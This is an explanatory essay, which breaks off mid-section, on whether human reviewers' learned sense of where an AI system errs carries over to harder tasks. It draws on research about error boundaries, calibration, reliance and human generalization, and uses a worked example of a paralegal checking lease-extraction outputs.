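# Whether reviewers' learned sense of an AI's errors carries over to harder tasks

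## What a reviewer learns about an AI's errors, and what it means for that to carry over

Many organisations that give work to an AI system also pay reviewers to check its outputs and accept, correct or reject them. Few reviewers have time to check everything with equal care, so they learn where a particular system tends to go wrong and focus there. Meanwhile, organisations keep giving these systems harder work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's own researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks to AI agents as the year went on. That leaves open whether a reviewer's sense of an AI's errors, learned on easier tasks, still works on harder ones.

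Suppose a paralegal at a property firm has spent eight months checking an AI assistant that reads residential leases and fills in a form with the rent, start date and notice period. The assistant is good at this, and most of its errors come from bad scans, so she no longer opens the leases that scanned cleanly. For the rest, she checks the figures against the page the assistant cites. The firm then gives the same assistant commercial leases, which come with schedules, side letters and amendments that replace clauses signed years earlier. She has never seen it fail on one of these, so she will probably start by looking for bad scans, the usual cause of the errors she has seen.

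### The error boundary and the mental model

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard terms for what the paralegal has learned. An AI's *error boundary* separates the inputs it handles correctly from those it gets wrong. Formally, the boundary is a function f that takes an input x and the AI's output h(x), and returns "true" if the output is correct and "false" if it is wrong. The reviewer's *mental model* is her belief about where that boundary lies. In its simplest form, it is a function m that returns "true" or "false" based on x′, the features of the task that she can see.

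The gap between x and x′ is a major reason the assistant's errors are hard to predict. The paralegal can see the quality of a scan at a glance, but she has to read the whole file to find out whether an amendment has replaced clause 14. If the assistant's errors depend on something she does not see, two leases can look alike to her even though the assistant gets one right and the other wrong. Bansal and colleagues call this kind of error boundary stochastic, and they give two other causes. The model may misclassify some cases near its decision line because it uses a simpler rule, or the outcome itself may be unpredictable. A realistic mental model of the errors is therefore probabilistic. It also depends on *cues*, the features of a task or an output that a reviewer takes as signs of error, such as a bad scan in the paralegal's case.

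*Transfer* means that a mental model a reviewer learned on one set of tasks stays accurate when she uses it on another set, here a harder one. The AI and f stay the same, but she now faces a part of the boundary she has never seen. A software update, by contrast, changes f itself and can make a good mental model wrong even when the new version is more accurate.

### Knowing how often, and knowing which

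A reviewer's beliefs about an AI can be accurate in two separate ways. *Calibration* is how closely the reviewer's confidence matches how often the AI is right. If the paralegal expects five bad forms in a hundred and there are five, she is calibrated. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell the right forms from the wrong ones. She could be calibrated and still not know which five forms are wrong.

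*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) compares two classifiers that each get half of their yes-or-no answers right. One answers at random, while the other fails in a pattern its user knows. Only the second is useful, because its user can tell when to believe it. The same distinction applies to an AI's knowledge of its own errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that language models can judge their uncertainty accurately in aggregate but are much worse at identifying which particular answers are wrong.

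Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both calibration and discrimination in people. Participants read a question with a language model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. To measure calibration, the researchers grouped the answers by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy. To measure discrimination, they used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People scored about 0.59 to 0.60 and were also overconfident on multiple-choice questions.

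In a follow-up experiment, longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so they were relying on a useless cue. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects of the questions, so their scores show a starting point, not what people can achieve with months of practice.

When a reviewer's mental model doesn't match the AI's error boundary, the reviewer will make one of two mistakes. *Overreliance* is accepting AI output that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting output that is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) connects these to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 distinction between misuse and disuse of automation. The goal is appropriate reliance, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition in which the person tells correct advice from incorrect advice and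 acts accordingly.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that definitions of this kind judge decisions by how they turned out. Someone who skips a check on an output with a 1% chance of being wrong has decided sensibly, even on the one occasion in a hundred when it is wrong. They set the standard instead at what a fully rational person with the same information would do. Their framework then compares three scores:

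- R, the best expected score anyone could reach with the information;
- Rᵐ, the best score open to someone who sides with the AI exactly as often as the real person does when the two disagree;
- B, the score the real person gets.

The difference R − Rᵐ is the loss from siding with the AI too often or too rarely, and Rᵐ − B is the loss from siding with it on the wrong occasions. Separating the two is useful for studying transfer because a move to harder tasks could cause either loss without the other.

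### Three kinds of difficulty

A task can be hard for people to do, hard for the model to do, or hard to check once someone has done it. A task that is hard in one of these ways is easy in another more often than one might expect.

Anagrams can be hard to solve but easy to check. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) rate the difficulty of tasks from 0 to 100 by the percentage of people whom others would expect to fail. The string "elmtweoascnednkg" scores 96.78, but anyone given the answer, "acknowledgements", can check it in under a minute by crossing off the sixteen letters. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives examples where checking is not so easy compared with doing the task. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every claim in an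 essay can take longer than writing it.

Tasks that are easy for people can also be hard for the model. For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 questions about pictures, and kept a question only if three annotators had independently answered it correctly. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of them with three tries at each. No model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. Su and colleagues had removed the questions that models already answered easily, so the figures are weak evidence about easy visual questions in general. Still, a reviewer can meet hundreds of tasks that look trivial but that the best of these models gets wrong.

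Companies tend to grade tasks by how long they would take a person. OpenAI does this for its research agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in the October results, agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour ones without human help. The kind of work made a bigger difference, with 79% success at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. A reviewer who judged risk by task length would have missed the larger gap. Human difficulty is still a somewhat useful guide. Zhou and colleagues found that models were right less often on the items people considered harder, although they made errors at every level of difficulty.

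The difficulty of checking also doesn't have to rise along with the other two. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) reported that a model needed about 75 tool calls to find a candidate answer and 18 to check one. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and all three judged steps correctly more often than they had produced correct steps. In both studies models did the checking, so the results may not hold for human reviewers.

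The reason a check is hard also matters. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues that "hard to verify" covers tasks with little in common. One distinction especially relevant to reviewers is between checks that take a lot of resources but work if someone does them, and easy checks that let errors through.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant processes 1,000 residential leases and gets 50 wrong. The paralegal's cue, the bad scan, marks 80% of the wrong forms and 10% of the right ones, which is 40 wrong forms and 95 right ones. Of the 865 unmarked forms, 10 are wrong, so an unmarked form has a 1.2% chance of being wrong.

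The assistant then handles 1,000 commercial leases and gets 300 wrong. The cue might work as well as before, or it might mark only 20% of the errors, because most of them now come from overlooked amendments, and the assistant can overlook an amendment even when it is scanned perfectly.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks, cue works as before | Hard tasks, cue marks 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 300 | 300 |
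| Marked outputs (wrong among them) | 135 (40) | 310 (240) | 130 (60) |
| Unmarked outputs (wrong among them) | 865 (10) | 690 (60) | 870 (240) |
| Chance that an unmarked output is wrong | 1.2% | 8.7% | 27.6% |

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and a missed error takes 50 minutes to fix later. If the check finds every error, it saves time on average whenever the chance of an error is above 2/50, or 4%. The paralegal formed her habit of skipping unmarked forms on tasks where that chance was 1.2%, so the habit was correct there. The same habit is a mistake at 8.7% and a large one at 27.6%.

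No real check finds every error, though. Suppose that comparing the form with the cited page catches 95% of the errors in marked residential leases, where the figure on the page either matches or does not. In commercial leases it catches only 60%, because the cited page may match the assistant's report while an amendment elsewhere overrides it. On the easy tasks, she misses 2 of the 40 marked errors and all 10 unmarked ones, for a total of 12 per thousand. On the hard tasks with the weakened cue, she misses 24 of the 60 marked errors and all 240 unmarked ones, for a total of 264 per thousand.

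A weaker check is worth doing only when errors are more likely. If it catches a share d of errors, it saves time only when the chance of an error exceeds 2/(50 × d), which is 6.7% when d is 60%. Both of the hard-task figures are still above that. Keeping the old habit on the hard tasks means 260 minutes of checking and 13,200 minutes of repairs. Checking every form, assuming the check works equally well on unmarked ones, takes 2,000 minutes and misses 120 errors, which take another 6,000 minutes to repair. This cuts the total from 13,460 minutes to 8,000, a large improvement but still a poor result.

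Most worryingly, the paralegal can't see the problem in her own records. On the residential leases she checks 135 forms and finds 38 errors, and on the commercial leases she checks 130 and finds 36, but the number of errors she misses has risen 22-fold. Unless somebody downstream reports the missed errors, or she opens some of the unmarked forms at random, she won't learn from her daily work that her mental model has stopped working.

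### What has to carry over

The expected error rate, the validity of the cues and the power of the check all changed between the first column of the table and the 264 missed errors. A reviewer's skill transfers in full only if her beliefs about all three remain accurate and the check still works, and any one of these conditions can fail on its own.

The expected error rate is how often the AI is wrong on this kind of work. In the middle column of the table, only this rate has changed. The cue still discriminates between right and wrong as well as it did before, with an AUC of 0.85 on both sets of tasks (counting ties as half), but the reviewer's calibration is off because the risk in an unmarked form has risen sevenfold. The expected error rate is the easiest of the three to correct, because someone can just tell the reviewer the new rate. Guo and colleagues suggest something similar for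 people with wrong beliefs about an AI's accuracy, which is to show them how it did on test cases it had not seen in training.

A cue's validity is how well it separates wrong outputs from right ones. In the last column, the AUC of the bad scan drops to 0.55, slightly below that of untrained participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. Telling the paralegal that 30% of the forms are now wrong would give her a good reason to check everything, which is what people do when they know the error rate but not where the errors are. It would not make a bad scan a better sign of which forms are wrong.

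The power of the check is the share of errors it catches when the reviewer looks. Better tools can raise it. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and that good test cases do much the same for code. How much this helps depends on how well the cues direct the reviewer to errors. If the cue had kept working on the commercial leases, the fall in the check's power from 95% to 60% would have let through 84 more errors per thousand. With the broken cue, it lets through only 21 more, because the reviewer checks so few of the errors.

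These components correspond only loosely to the kinds of difficulty. The error rate depends on how hard the task is for the model, and the power of the check depends on how hard the answer is to check. The validity of a cue depends on why the AI errs, which no difficulty score measures. A reviewer can feel how hard a task is for people, but that difficulty doesn't directly determine any of these components.

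A reviewer with an accurate mental model of an AI's errors can still be too unwilling to check for them. Reviewers may become complacent and check less than the error rate warrants, usually after a run of successes, or they may show automation bias by following a recommendation instead of looking for evidence themselves.

### How to test transfer directly

To test whether what people learn about an AI's errors carries over to harder tasks, an experiment could train one group on easy tasks and another on hard tasks from the same AI, then test both on the same new hard outputs. The difference between the groups would show how much worse people do when they have learned on easy tasks instead of hard ones. Without the second group, a drop in performance on hard tasks would be difficult to interpret, because people might have learned the wrong thing or hard outputs might be harder for anybody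 to judge. A third group with no training would show whether learning on easy tasks helped at all or did harm. Bansal and colleagues showed in a simple game that people can learn an error boundary by trial and error, and this design would add a change of difficulty between the learning and the use.

The AI has to stay the same throughout the test, since an update would change which tasks it gets wrong. The test should also use errors the AI makes on its own. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes experiments that artificially change whether the AI or the person performs better, which suits a test of whether people notice bad advice. But planted errors would spoil a test of transfer, because the experimenter chooses where they occur, so they don't follow the AI's real pattern of errors.

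The experimenters would have to grade the tasks separately for each kind of difficulty. *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, shows one way to do part of this. Thirty adults answered its questions, and it classes an item as easy for people if at least 80% of the answers were right and as hard if fewer than 70% were. It then looks at how AI models did on the same items. To measure how hard outputs are to check, the experimenters could give a new group of people outputs they already know are wrong, with a fixed time for each, and score the outputs by the share of errors people catch.

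The effect of task difficulty is hard to separate from the effect of seeing more errors. With the error rates in the worked example, 100 easy outputs contain 5 errors and 100 hard outputs contain 30, so the group that learns on hard tasks sees six times as many errors. If that group does better, the larger number of examples might be the only reason. Adding more wrong outputs to the easy set would even out the count, but it would also teach the group that learns on easy tasks a false error rate. The best option is probably to use two pairs of groups, one matched on the number of outputs and the other on the number of errors.

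Participants would get no feedback during the test, so that they could not learn the hard tasks from it. They would first estimate the share of outputs that are wrong. Then, for each output, they would give a probability that it is correct and choose whether to pay for a check. On a random subset, they would have to check regardless of their choice, so that the experimenters could measure how well checking detects errors in general, not only on outputs that already looked suspicious. Half of each group would be told the true error rate before starting. If that closed the gap between those who learned on easy tasks and those who learned on hard ones, only the expected error rate had failed to transfer. If the gap remained and showed up in the AUC, the cues had failed to transfer. A difference on the forced checks would mean that the groups had learned to check differently, which information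 about error rates or cues would not fix.

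## How people learn where an AI errs

Reviewers mostly learn an AI's error boundary by trial and error. A reviewer accepts an output or checks it, finds out whether it was right, and adjusts her idea of which outputs to trust. How well this works depends on the shape of the boundary and the feedback she gets, and both are likely to be worse for learning on harder tasks.

### Learning Marvin's mistakes

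Bansal and colleagues used a game to show that people can learn an AI's error boundary. Workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk worked on a simulated assembly line. Objects of different shapes, sizes and colours came past, and an AI called Marvin labelled each one as defective or not. The worker could accept the label or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. If p is the chance that Marvin is wrong, accepting makes money on average only when 4(1 − p) is greater than 16p, or when p is below 20%.

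The researchers randomly generated the rule for which objects were defective, so workers could not judge the objects themselves. They could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin erred. This design isolates that learning well, but the workers lacked the knowledge of the work that most reviewers start with.

On average, the workers learned, and the gap between what they earned and what someone who knew Marvin's boundary would have earned shrank over the rounds. Bansal and colleagues also published one worker's log, which *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) reprints with a label for each stage. Marvin erred only on small circles. The worker accepted a wrong label on a small red circle, lost 16 cents, and began to override Marvin on small red circles. At one stage she overrode him on red circles in general. Meanwhile, she accepted wrong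 labels on small blue circles three times before she learned to override those. After one more mistake on a small red circle, she overrode Marvin on every small circle, whatever its colour. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

A mental model like her first one is *over-fitted*, meaning that it leaves out cases where the AI errs. An *over-generalised* model includes cases that the AI gets right. Hers would have been over-generalised if she had overridden Marvin on all small shapes. Her rule about red circles had both faults, since it left out small blue circles and included large red ones.

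In the game, over-generalising cost 4 cents for each needless override and over-fitting cost 16 cents for each wrong label accepted. For a reviewer at work, the bigger difference may be how she discovers the fault. If her model is over-generalised, she can see that she is checking too much because the outputs she opens keep turning out to be fine, but if it is over-fitted, the errors are in outputs she never opens. The worker found out about small blue circles because she immediately lost 16 cents. The paralegal's rule about bad scans is over-fitted once she moves to commercial leases, but when she misses an amendment, nothing alerts her that day.

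These results probably make the learning look somewhat easier than it is. The researchers hired 25 workers for each version of the game and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam. Some of those workers may have tried to learn the boundary and failed.

### What makes a boundary learnable

Bansal and colleagues varied how simple the boundary between the AI's errors and successes was, how consistently it separated the two, and how many features the task had.

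To test simplicity, the researchers compared a single pattern of errors, such as "red and square", with two patterns, such as "red and square, or small and circle". Workers scored lower over the last 50 rounds when there were two patterns to learn. But with the number of features held constant, scores rose as a single pattern grew from two conditions towards six. The researchers suggest this was because the errors became more specific. Their definition of simplicity counts extra conditions as extra complexity, so this result fits it poorly. The lower scores seem to come from having a second, separate pattern to learn rather than from a longer description.

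Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features rose from two to seven. One likely reason is that workers had more possible explanations for Marvin's errors to rule out. If each feature has two possible values, three features allow 12 two-condition patterns and seven allow 84. If Marvin might have two such patterns, the number of possible pairs rises from 66 to 3,486.

To test consistency, the researchers varied how often Marvin erred inside and outside the pattern. The table shows their four versions and the average value of accepting a label in each, calculated from the game's payoffs.

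| Errors outside the pattern | Errors inside the pattern | Value of accepting outside | Value of accepting inside | Workers choosing the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | +4 cents | −16 cents | rose to 100% |
| 0% | 85% | +4 cents | −13 cents | rose to 100% |
| 0% | 70% | +4 cents | −10 cents | rose to 100% |
| 15% | 85% | +1 cent | −13 cents | stayed near 50% |

Workers could cope with an AI that was sometimes right where they expected it to be wrong, although this made them more suspicious. In the 70% version, there were more rounds in which fewer than half of the workers trusted Marvin even though it was right. Workers barely improved when Marvin also erred outside the pattern. Some of this may have been reasonable caution, because accepting a label outside the pattern then earned only 1 cent on average, so a worker who computed everything gave up very little.

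None of these experiments varied task difficulty, so any lesson about harder tasks is an inference, but all three properties seem likely to get worse. A hard task usually has more steps, and each step can fail in its own way. On a commercial lease, the assistant might overlook an amendment, misread a schedule or apply a side letter to the wrong tenant. The longer file also has more features that could explain any given error, so the paralegal has more to rule out. The errors will probably also look less consistent to her, because they depend more on pages she has not read and because the model's errors may become more random.

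People can sometimes learn quickly where an AI errs even on hard tasks, because difficulty affects this learning only by changing the pattern of errors. If the assistant failed on every lease with an amendment and on no others, the paralegal could probably learn that in a week, however hard the leases were.

There is little research on which patterns of AI error people learn best. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that few earlier studies had compared different patterns. Research on automated warnings is a partial substitute. In *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) used a simulated drone collision-avoidance task to compare aids that tend to miss dangers with aids that tend to give false alarms. Earlier work had found that the two kinds of error affect people's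 behaviour differently, but it was unclear whether this was because one kind is easier to notice or because of how much people trust the aid. If ease of noticing explains the difference, misses are a problem for reviewers because, unlike a false alarm, which is obvious once someone looks, a miss gives them no reason to look.

### When the boundary moves

Learning where an AI errs takes time, and the AI may change before the reviewer has made much use of what she learned. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied this with the same kind of game, replacing Marvin with a more accurate version partway through. The team of worker and AI did better if the new version erred only where the old one had, but did worse than before if it made new errors where workers had learned to trust it, even though the AI had improved.

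The researchers call an update *compatible* to the extent that it preserves the old version's successes. They measure this as a share:

compatibility = inputs that both versions get right ÷ inputs that the old version got right

Suppose the paralegal's assistant gets an update while she is still working on residential leases. The old version got 50 forms in 1,000 wrong, 40 of them on bad scans and 10 on clean ones. The new version gets 30 wrong, but 25 of these are on clean scans, and the old version got 20 of those 25 right. If those 20 are the only new errors, the new version gets right 930 of the 950 forms that the old one got right, so compatibility is about 98%. But the paralegal still opens only the bad scans, so even if she catches every error there, the number she misses rises from 10 to 25. Compatibility can be high even when more errors are missed, because it doesn't measure whether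 the new errors fall where the reviewer has stopped looking.

Bansal and colleagues then tested ordinary machine-learning methods on three high-stakes classification tasks and found that they do not produce compatible updates. Standard training optimizes only overall accuracy, so new errors count no more than old ones. The researchers therefore added a penalty for new errors. Raising the penalty makes updates more compatible but less accurate, and they report that the first gains in compatibility generally reduced accuracy less than later ones.

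When an AI moves to harder tasks, a reviewer's rules for spotting its errors still work on the old tasks, whereas a model update can break them there too. She may keep seeing the rules succeed every day, which could make it harder to notice that they fail on the harder tasks. The two changes will often come together, since a better model is a common reason to hand over harder work. If errors then get through, the reviewer will have trouble telling which change caused them.

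### What people believe before and after feedback

Marvin's workers started with almost nothing to go on, but most people have expectations of an AI before they see it work. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans’ Mental Models of AI*, measured these expectations and how they changed. They adapted item response theory, which test designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its basic form, the score x of person i on problem set j is

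x_ij = f(a_i − d_j)

where a_i is the person's ability, d_j is the difficulty of the set, and f turns the difference into a score with some random variation. Kelly and colleagues applied the same equation to beliefs. If a participant estimates an AI's score on many sets, the researchers can work backwards to the ability she credits it with and to how hard she thinks each set is for it.

In their experiment, 203 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of the participants then saw the real scores. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate as the human partners on each topic, so any difference in the estimates came from what participants believed about AI.

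Participants who got no feedback rated the AI 3.0 points out of 12 above themselves on average, and other people only 0.8 points above. With feedback, participants adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that, but the estimates never fully reached the partner's true performance. After all 16 sets, they still rated a high-accuracy AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person.

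Participants also learned a little about the AI's strengths and weaknesses. A version of the equation with a separate ability for each topic predicted their later estimates better than a version with a single ability. It typically assigned about 18% probability to the estimate a participant made, compared with 16% for the single-ability version and 8% for a random guess. But participants expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together much more than a person's. After the first round with a low-accuracy AI, they lowered their estimates on all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where they had already been too pessimistic.

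Kelly and colleagues describe this as a bias towards seeing AI as having one general intelligence. Some of it may be a reasonable response to limited evidence. An AI that gets half of its answers right will typically score about 1.7 points above or below its average on any 12 questions, through chance alone. Each participant saw only four sets per topic, so it made sense to rely on the overall average. But that can't be the whole explanation, because participants had the same amount of evidence about human partners and distinguished more between those partners' abilities on different topics.

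This matters for the paralegal because a reviewer who thinks of an AI as generally good or generally bad will apply a belief about one kind of work to another where it doesn't hold. But the experiment measured only beliefs about scores, so it is evidence about how people learn an AI's error rate on a topic, not about whether participants could have picked out the wrong answers within a set.

People may only partly learn even how often an AI errs. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Those who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24 cents, and those who had seen five bid 21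 cents. For someone who doesn't mind risk, these bids imply expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%, compared with the 90%, 70% and 50% they had seen. The implied rates fell by only 12 points across the groups, while the observed rates fell by 40. The bids are an imperfect measure of belief, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's.

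### The feedback that learning needs

The people in these experiments learned from prompt, accurate feedback. Marvin's workers saw their reward after every decision, and participants in the trivia experiment saw the real scores after every set. In *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, Holstein and Satzger (2025) propose a theoretical framework in which feedback on performance develops a person's sense of where her own abilities and the AI's differ. They also point out that people filter new information through their existing mental models and may resist evidence that contradicts them. If so, a reviewer with a settled idea of an AI's errors needs clearer feedback than a beginner does.

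Reviewers tend to get less feedback of any kind on hard tasks, which take longer, so they see fewer of them. The worker in the log needed about 45 rounds to get past most of her mistakes, and the AI's error pattern involved only two conditions among three features. Someone who reviews two long pieces of work a day would need about a month to see 45 examples, and the error pattern would probably be more complicated. An organisation can shorten the learning period by giving reviewers a list of known failure patterns, but somebody has to discover those patterns from feedback first.

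The feedback is also less likely to be correct on the commercial leases. In the earlier example, the paralegal checks and passes 97 residential forms, of which only 2 are wrong. She passes 94 commercial leases, of which 24 are wrong, so about a quarter of the leases she remembers as the AI's successes are errors, and she has no way to tell which ones.

The experiments with Marvin suggest how imperfect checking affects learning. Suppose the assistant always fails on leases with a certain kind of amendment, but the paralegal's check catches only 60% of those failures. She will think it gets such leases wrong 60% of the time. This resembles the versions of the game in which Marvin erred only inside the pattern, but not every time, and workers eventually learned those. The greater danger may be that reviewers on hard tasks will sometimes misunderstand a correct answer and record it as an error.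 Errors then seem to occur both inside and outside the pattern, and workers barely improved in the versions of the game where that happened.

Finally, reviewers may not learn until much later whether the AI got a hard task right. A wrong notice period in a commercial lease might be discovered only when a tenant tries to leave, several years after the paralegal approved the form. By then she may not remember what the file looked like or why she trusted it. The firm will probably also have updated the assistant several times, so even if she works out what went wrong, the error boundary she learns about may no longer exist.

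## How people extrapolate from the errors they have seen

Until she gets feedback on the commercial leases, the paralegal has to guess how the assistant will do on them from how it did on residential ones. Most people who use AI have to make similar guesses, because nobody can try a system on every task before relying on it. Researchers have measured how these guesses change when someone sees an AI succeed or fail. The guesses follow a pattern, but people seem to base them largely on what they know about other people.

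### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, gave this kind of guess a formal definition. For a given AI, let b(x) be the probability a person assigns to its getting question x right. Once the person has seen how the AI answered a different question, x′, the revised probability is b(x | x′). Vafa and colleagues call this the *human generalization function*, and the change in belief is

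Δ = b(x | x′) − b(x)

Someone who sees a language model solve a college physics problem might raise their estimate of its ability in elementary mathematics but not in Japanese literature.

To measure the function, the researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered another question, and let them revise their estimate. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections of AI tests and ranged from college medicine to logic puzzles. The survey produced 18,972 judgements.

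For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so Vafa and colleagues describe the function as *sparse*. To find enough changes to study, they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would shift people's beliefs, and used those pairs more often in later stages. The full dataset therefore overstates how readily people generalise. But a random pair might combine a question about a sitcom with one about arithmetic, and it is sensible to infer nothing from one about the other. Two kinds of lease have much more in common, so the paralegal probably will generalise between them.

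People also generalised in similar ways. BERT could predict which question pairs would change people's beliefs with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a rule based only on whether the first answer was right. In a smaller follow-up on chemistry and logic questions, people's revised estimates were better calibrated for other people than for language models.

### What an easy success or failure tells people

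Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT's average predicted probability that people would change their estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The survey responses showed a similar pattern. Both figures are probably too high because BERT was trained on pairs that the researchers had chosen to change people's minds, but the gap between them is informative.

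MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), a news article about the research, reports that participants tended to think a model's performance on simple questions had little bearing on its performance on complex ones. The paper itself supports this only for right answers, and only with a prediction about one pair of questions, a basic one about colour followed by a complex one about chemistry. BERT predicted that seeing a right answer about colour would probably not change people's estimate for chemistry, but that seeing a wrong answer was more likely to change it. Vafa and colleagues suggest that people may be comparing the difficulty of the questions, but stress that such interpretations do not hold universally.

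There is a good reason why a success and a failure on an easy task should count differently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one gets 99% of easy tasks and 80% of hard tasks right, while a weak one gets 90% and 30%. Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to update a probability on new evidence, then produces these figures:

| What the person has seen | Chance that the AI is strong | Expected success on a new hard task |
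|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 55% |
| One success on an easy task | 52% | 56% |
| One failure on an easy task | 9% | 35% |
| One success on a hard task | 73% | 66% |
| One failure on a hard task | 22% | 41% |
| Twenty successes on easy tasks | 87% | 74% |

One success on an easy task is almost no evidence that an AI will do well on hard tasks, because a weak AI would probably have succeeded too. But twenty in a row raise the expected success rate on hard tasks by 19 percentage points. Similarly, a long record on residential leases could convince the paralegal that the assistant will do well on commercial ones, even though she learns very little from each form. To conclude this, she would have to assume that an AI that is better at easy tasks is also better at hard ones.

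Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people make this assumption about AI because they make it about each other. They also propose that people judge what is difficult for an AI partly by what is difficult for a person:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

Here λ is between 0 and 1, and a higher value means more of what they call *human projection*.

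To test this, the researchers used 414 school mathematics problems and measured difficulty by the share of people who got each one wrong. A 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of them right, and did about equally well on the problems people found easy and the ones they found hard. Participants expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

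Each participant then estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one very hard problem, saw its result on a different problem, and revised the estimate. As in the invented example, people reacted more to a success if the problem was hard and more to a failure if it was easy. Based on the published regression slopes, success on a hard problem raised the estimate about 13 points more than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy problem lowered it about 5 points more than failure on a hard one.

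Projection misled these participants because ChatGPT's accuracy on these problems was unrelated to how hard people find them. Zhou and colleagues found that several language models do get worse on tasks that people find harder. With such models, it is correct to expect more errors on those tasks, but that expectation would not lead the paralegal to look for amendments.

How strongly people project is less clear. In the mathematics experiment, as problems got harder, people's expectations of ChatGPT fell about half as steeply as their expectations of other people. Kelly and colleagues found an even weaker link in their trivia experiment. When participants who got no feedback thought they had done badly on a set of questions, they also expected less of another person, but they predicted similar scores for an AI however they rated themselves. But *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*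 (2025) reports that when people predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user, their predictions were, on average, closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

Repeated feedback does not necessarily correct the assumption. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 participants assign each of 60 problems to either an AI or a person and then see whether their pick solved it. The AI solved 66% of both grade-school and high-school problems, while people solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones. The best policy was to use the AI only for high-school problems. But someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI can't settle on that policy, because they would take an AI that beats people on hard problems to be more able in general, and so better on easy ones too.

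Participants' choices depended on how the researchers presented the AI. When they called it Morgan and gave it a humanlike logo, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds of problem and 55% chose the best policy. When they presented the same AI as a "black box", 15% chose it for both kinds and 73% chose the best policy. In an earlier sample, 309 people did not see the school level of the problems. They were also less likely to choose the AI for both kinds when it was presented as a black box, but they were no more likely to choose the best policy. Making an AI seem less human may therefore weaken a bad assumption without showing people what to believe instead.

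### Why a more capable model can be harder to predict

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models. One answers every arithmetic question correctly but no other questions. The other also answers multivariable calculus questions correctly but fails on single-variable calculus, which people study first. The second model is at least as good on every question, yet a user who sees it handle multivariable calculus may trust it with all of mathematics and get wrong answers on single-variable calculus. A user who knows the first model's limits will ask it only for arithmetic and get no wrong answers.

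To see whether real models cause this problem, the researchers scored eight of them on how well people's expectations matched their performance. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the person's belief that it will be right, the score for one question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The first part of the score rewards confidence in right answers. The second rewards doubt about wrong ones, and a larger α gives it more weight. Each value of α corresponds to a user who relies on the AI only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers divide the average score by the best possible score, so the result runs from 0 to 1.

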